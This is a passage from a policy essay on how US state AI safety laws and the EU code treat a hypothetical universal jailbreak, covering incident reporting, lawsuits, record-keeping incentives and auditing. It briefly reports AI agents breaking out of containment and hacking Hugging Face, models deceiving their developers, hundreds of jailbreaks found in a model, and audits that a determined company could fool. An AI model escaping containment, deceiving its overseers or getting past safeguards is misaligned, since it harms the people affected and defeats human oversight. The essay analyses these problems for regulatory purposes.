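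California may go further. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on a December 2026 proposal to station independent auditors inside the leading companies. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another new bill, SB 27, which would make companies wait before using new models for AI research, much as Westover recommends.

### One jailbreak under four laws

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 an outside researcher shows a developer a universal jailbreak for its released model. The jailbreak gets past the safeguards against biological weapons, but there is no sign that anyone has misused it. The developer is large enough for all four laws to apply and has signed the EU's code.

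| Question | EU, under the code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Must it tell anyone? | Probably the AI Office, in an updated Model Report | No |
| Must it fix the jailbreak by a deadline? | It must keep the risk acceptable, but has no fixed deadline | Only if its own framework sets one |
| Must it revise its risk assessment? | Yes, if the jailbreak materially undermines its justification | Only if its own framework requires this |
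| Must it withdraw the model? | Only if it can't make the risk acceptable in another way, or the Commission orders it | Only if its own framework requires this |

The states require reports of "critical safety incidents". Except where a model deceives its own developer, an incident counts only if it caused actual harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that California said this did not meet the reporting threshold. A jailbreak that nobody has used is even further from meeting it.

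The developer can therefore legally keep quiet in all three states, but it can't lie. If it tells customers in February that it knows of no universal jailbreak, it risks a penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, an employee who works on these risks and reasonably believes the company is creating a specific and substantial danger can report the danger to the state attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

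In the EU, what a developer must do after someone finds a universal jailbreak depends largely on what it wrote before release. If its justification assumed that nobody would find one, the discovery undermines that justification, and the developer has to update its Model Report within a reasonable time. A developer that had assumed someone would find one every few months, and had shown that the risk would still be acceptable, might not need to change anything. Developers therefore have a good reason to plan for their safeguards to fail.

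Suppose that in March someone uses the jailbreak in an attack that kills 60 people. New York and Illinois require the developer to report the attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and California requires a report within 15 days of discovering it. The EU code requires a first report within ten days of the developer learning that its model was involved. If the attack kills 40 people, injures nobody else and does little damage to property, the developer probably doesn't have to report it to any of the three states. It still has to report it under the EU code, which requires a report after even one death.

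*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, concludes that the state needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California could add confirmed universal jailbreaks to the list of reportable incidents, at least those that get a model to help with weapons that could kill many people, and keep the reports confidential.

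Such a rule would need a careful threshold. FAR.AI's two searches found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, but many may have exploited the same few weaknesses, so 448 separate reports would be of little use. A better rule would require one report per underlying weakness, stating when it was discovered and when it was repaired. The state would also have to require companies to keep testing, because otherwise they could avoid reporting weaknesses by not looking for them.

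### Lawsuits and investigations

Other laws apply once someone has suffered harm or a company has misled its customers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

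The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC is relying on its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a new AI law. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing by either company.

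These cases concern the difference between what a company tells the public and what it knows, so a company that advertised strong safeguards after learning that they had failed could face a similar claim. But a company that honestly described weak safeguards would be much harder to accuse of deception, and people hurt by its model would have to rely on other legal grounds, such as negligence.

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in damage.

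As introduced, the bill would protect a developer whose carelessness contributed to 100 deaths, but not one whose carelessness contributed to 99. It also requires the developer to have followed its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a developer could carelessly mishandle a jailbreak report after release and keep its protection, as long as its conduct wasn't reckless.

OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026, while Anthropic lobbied against it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount. OpenAI later withdrew its support after public criticism. The law Illinois enacted in July leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place but, like New York's law, doesn't give injured people a new right to sue.

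### Why a company might not write it down

To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. An internal message showing that the company knew about a jailbreak and left it open for two months would be strong evidence of that, so the company may prefer that employees not put such things in writing.

In an invented example, a jailbreak has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. If the company records the jailbreak and works on fixing it, the chance of harm halves. But the record also raises an injured person's chance of winning in court from 20% to 60%. The table shows what the company can expect to pay under different rules.

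| Legal rule | No record | Record and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with the record as evidence | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Negligence, but courts can't use the record | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Negligence, but a missing record counts against the company | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Strict liability, where the company always pays | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |

The first rule is the only one under which the company saves money by not keeping a record, even though keeping one would prevent $500,000 of expected harm. The figures exclude the cost of the repair and the damage to the company's reputation. A company could also try to fix a jailbreak without writing anything down, but its staff would struggle to test the repair or warn their colleagues.

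Protecting good-faith records, as in the second row, has a precedent in medicine. Under the US *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act* (2005), courts generally can't use the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised outside organisations, though they can use ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of a jailbreak but not the basic facts, such as when it received the report and when it fixed the problem. To qualify, the company should have to tell a regulator and repair the weakness promptly. Without those conditions, it could use the rule to hide evidence from the people it had harmed.

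SB 3444 would probably not solve the problem. If injured people had to prove recklessness, they would need to show what the company knew. Its internal records would become even more valuable to them, so a cautious lawyer might advise staff to write down less.

The option in the third row seems the most promising, because it rewards record-keeping without taking evidence away from injured people. Legislators could require developers to log every credible jailbreak report and let courts draw conclusions if the log is missing. The state laws already take a small step in this direction by requiring developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but they don't require a log of jailbreaks. Reports from outsiders also help, since a researcher who emails a company keeps a copy.

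The states also exempt incident reports from public records requests, which keeps dangerous details away from attackers. A court can still order a company to hand over its own copy, so the exemption removes only some of the legal risk of writing things down.

### Can an auditor check a secret?

These records are of little use to the public unless someone outside the company can see them. Publishing them in full could help attackers, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors already do. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI companies' models or review their safety practices, so they might gain from more auditing, but the idea doesn't depend on who does the auditing.

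If a company claims that it fixes universal jailbreaks within five days, an auditor could check by comparing the date of each report with the date of the repair and running the old jailbreaks again. The auditor could publish the result without revealing any prompts. It could also send test requests through every product and contractor platform to confirm that the classifiers are running, which would have been an easy way to find the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

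Checking whether the company's records are complete is much harder. The auditor could collect 20 jailbreak reports from government testers and independent researchers, then look for them in the company's log. If 17 are there, the log is probably missing about 15% of outside reports, though the true share could be quite different because the sample is so small. This method can't show how many weaknesses the company's own staff found and never recorded.

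Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The second requires deeper access and is their near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors can rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, audits can catch mistakes and exaggerated claims, but a company determined to mislead its auditor might succeed.

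An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse when its main assumptions stop being true, with automated monitoring between full audits. Illinois requires only an annual audit. If the auditor checks only the settings in use on the day of the visit, a gap in the safeguards could last eleven months between audits without being detected.

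The Illinois audit is also limited in scope, because it checks companies against their own standards, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. If a company accepted a huge risk that its framework allowed, the auditor would have to report that the company had complied. But the audit does cover the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could compare a company's public claims about its safeguards with its internal test results.

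The Illinois law gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The company can make them read it on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions seem reasonable for material that can include working jailbreaks, provided the auditors can still record enough to support their conclusions. Giving state officials only a redacted copy of the audit report is harder to justify. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators full reports in some cases, and Illinois could do this without making them public, since the law already exempts unredacted reports from public records requests.

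The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois forbids the company and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. That body could give several auditors the same company records, with errors planted in them, and publish how many errors each found.
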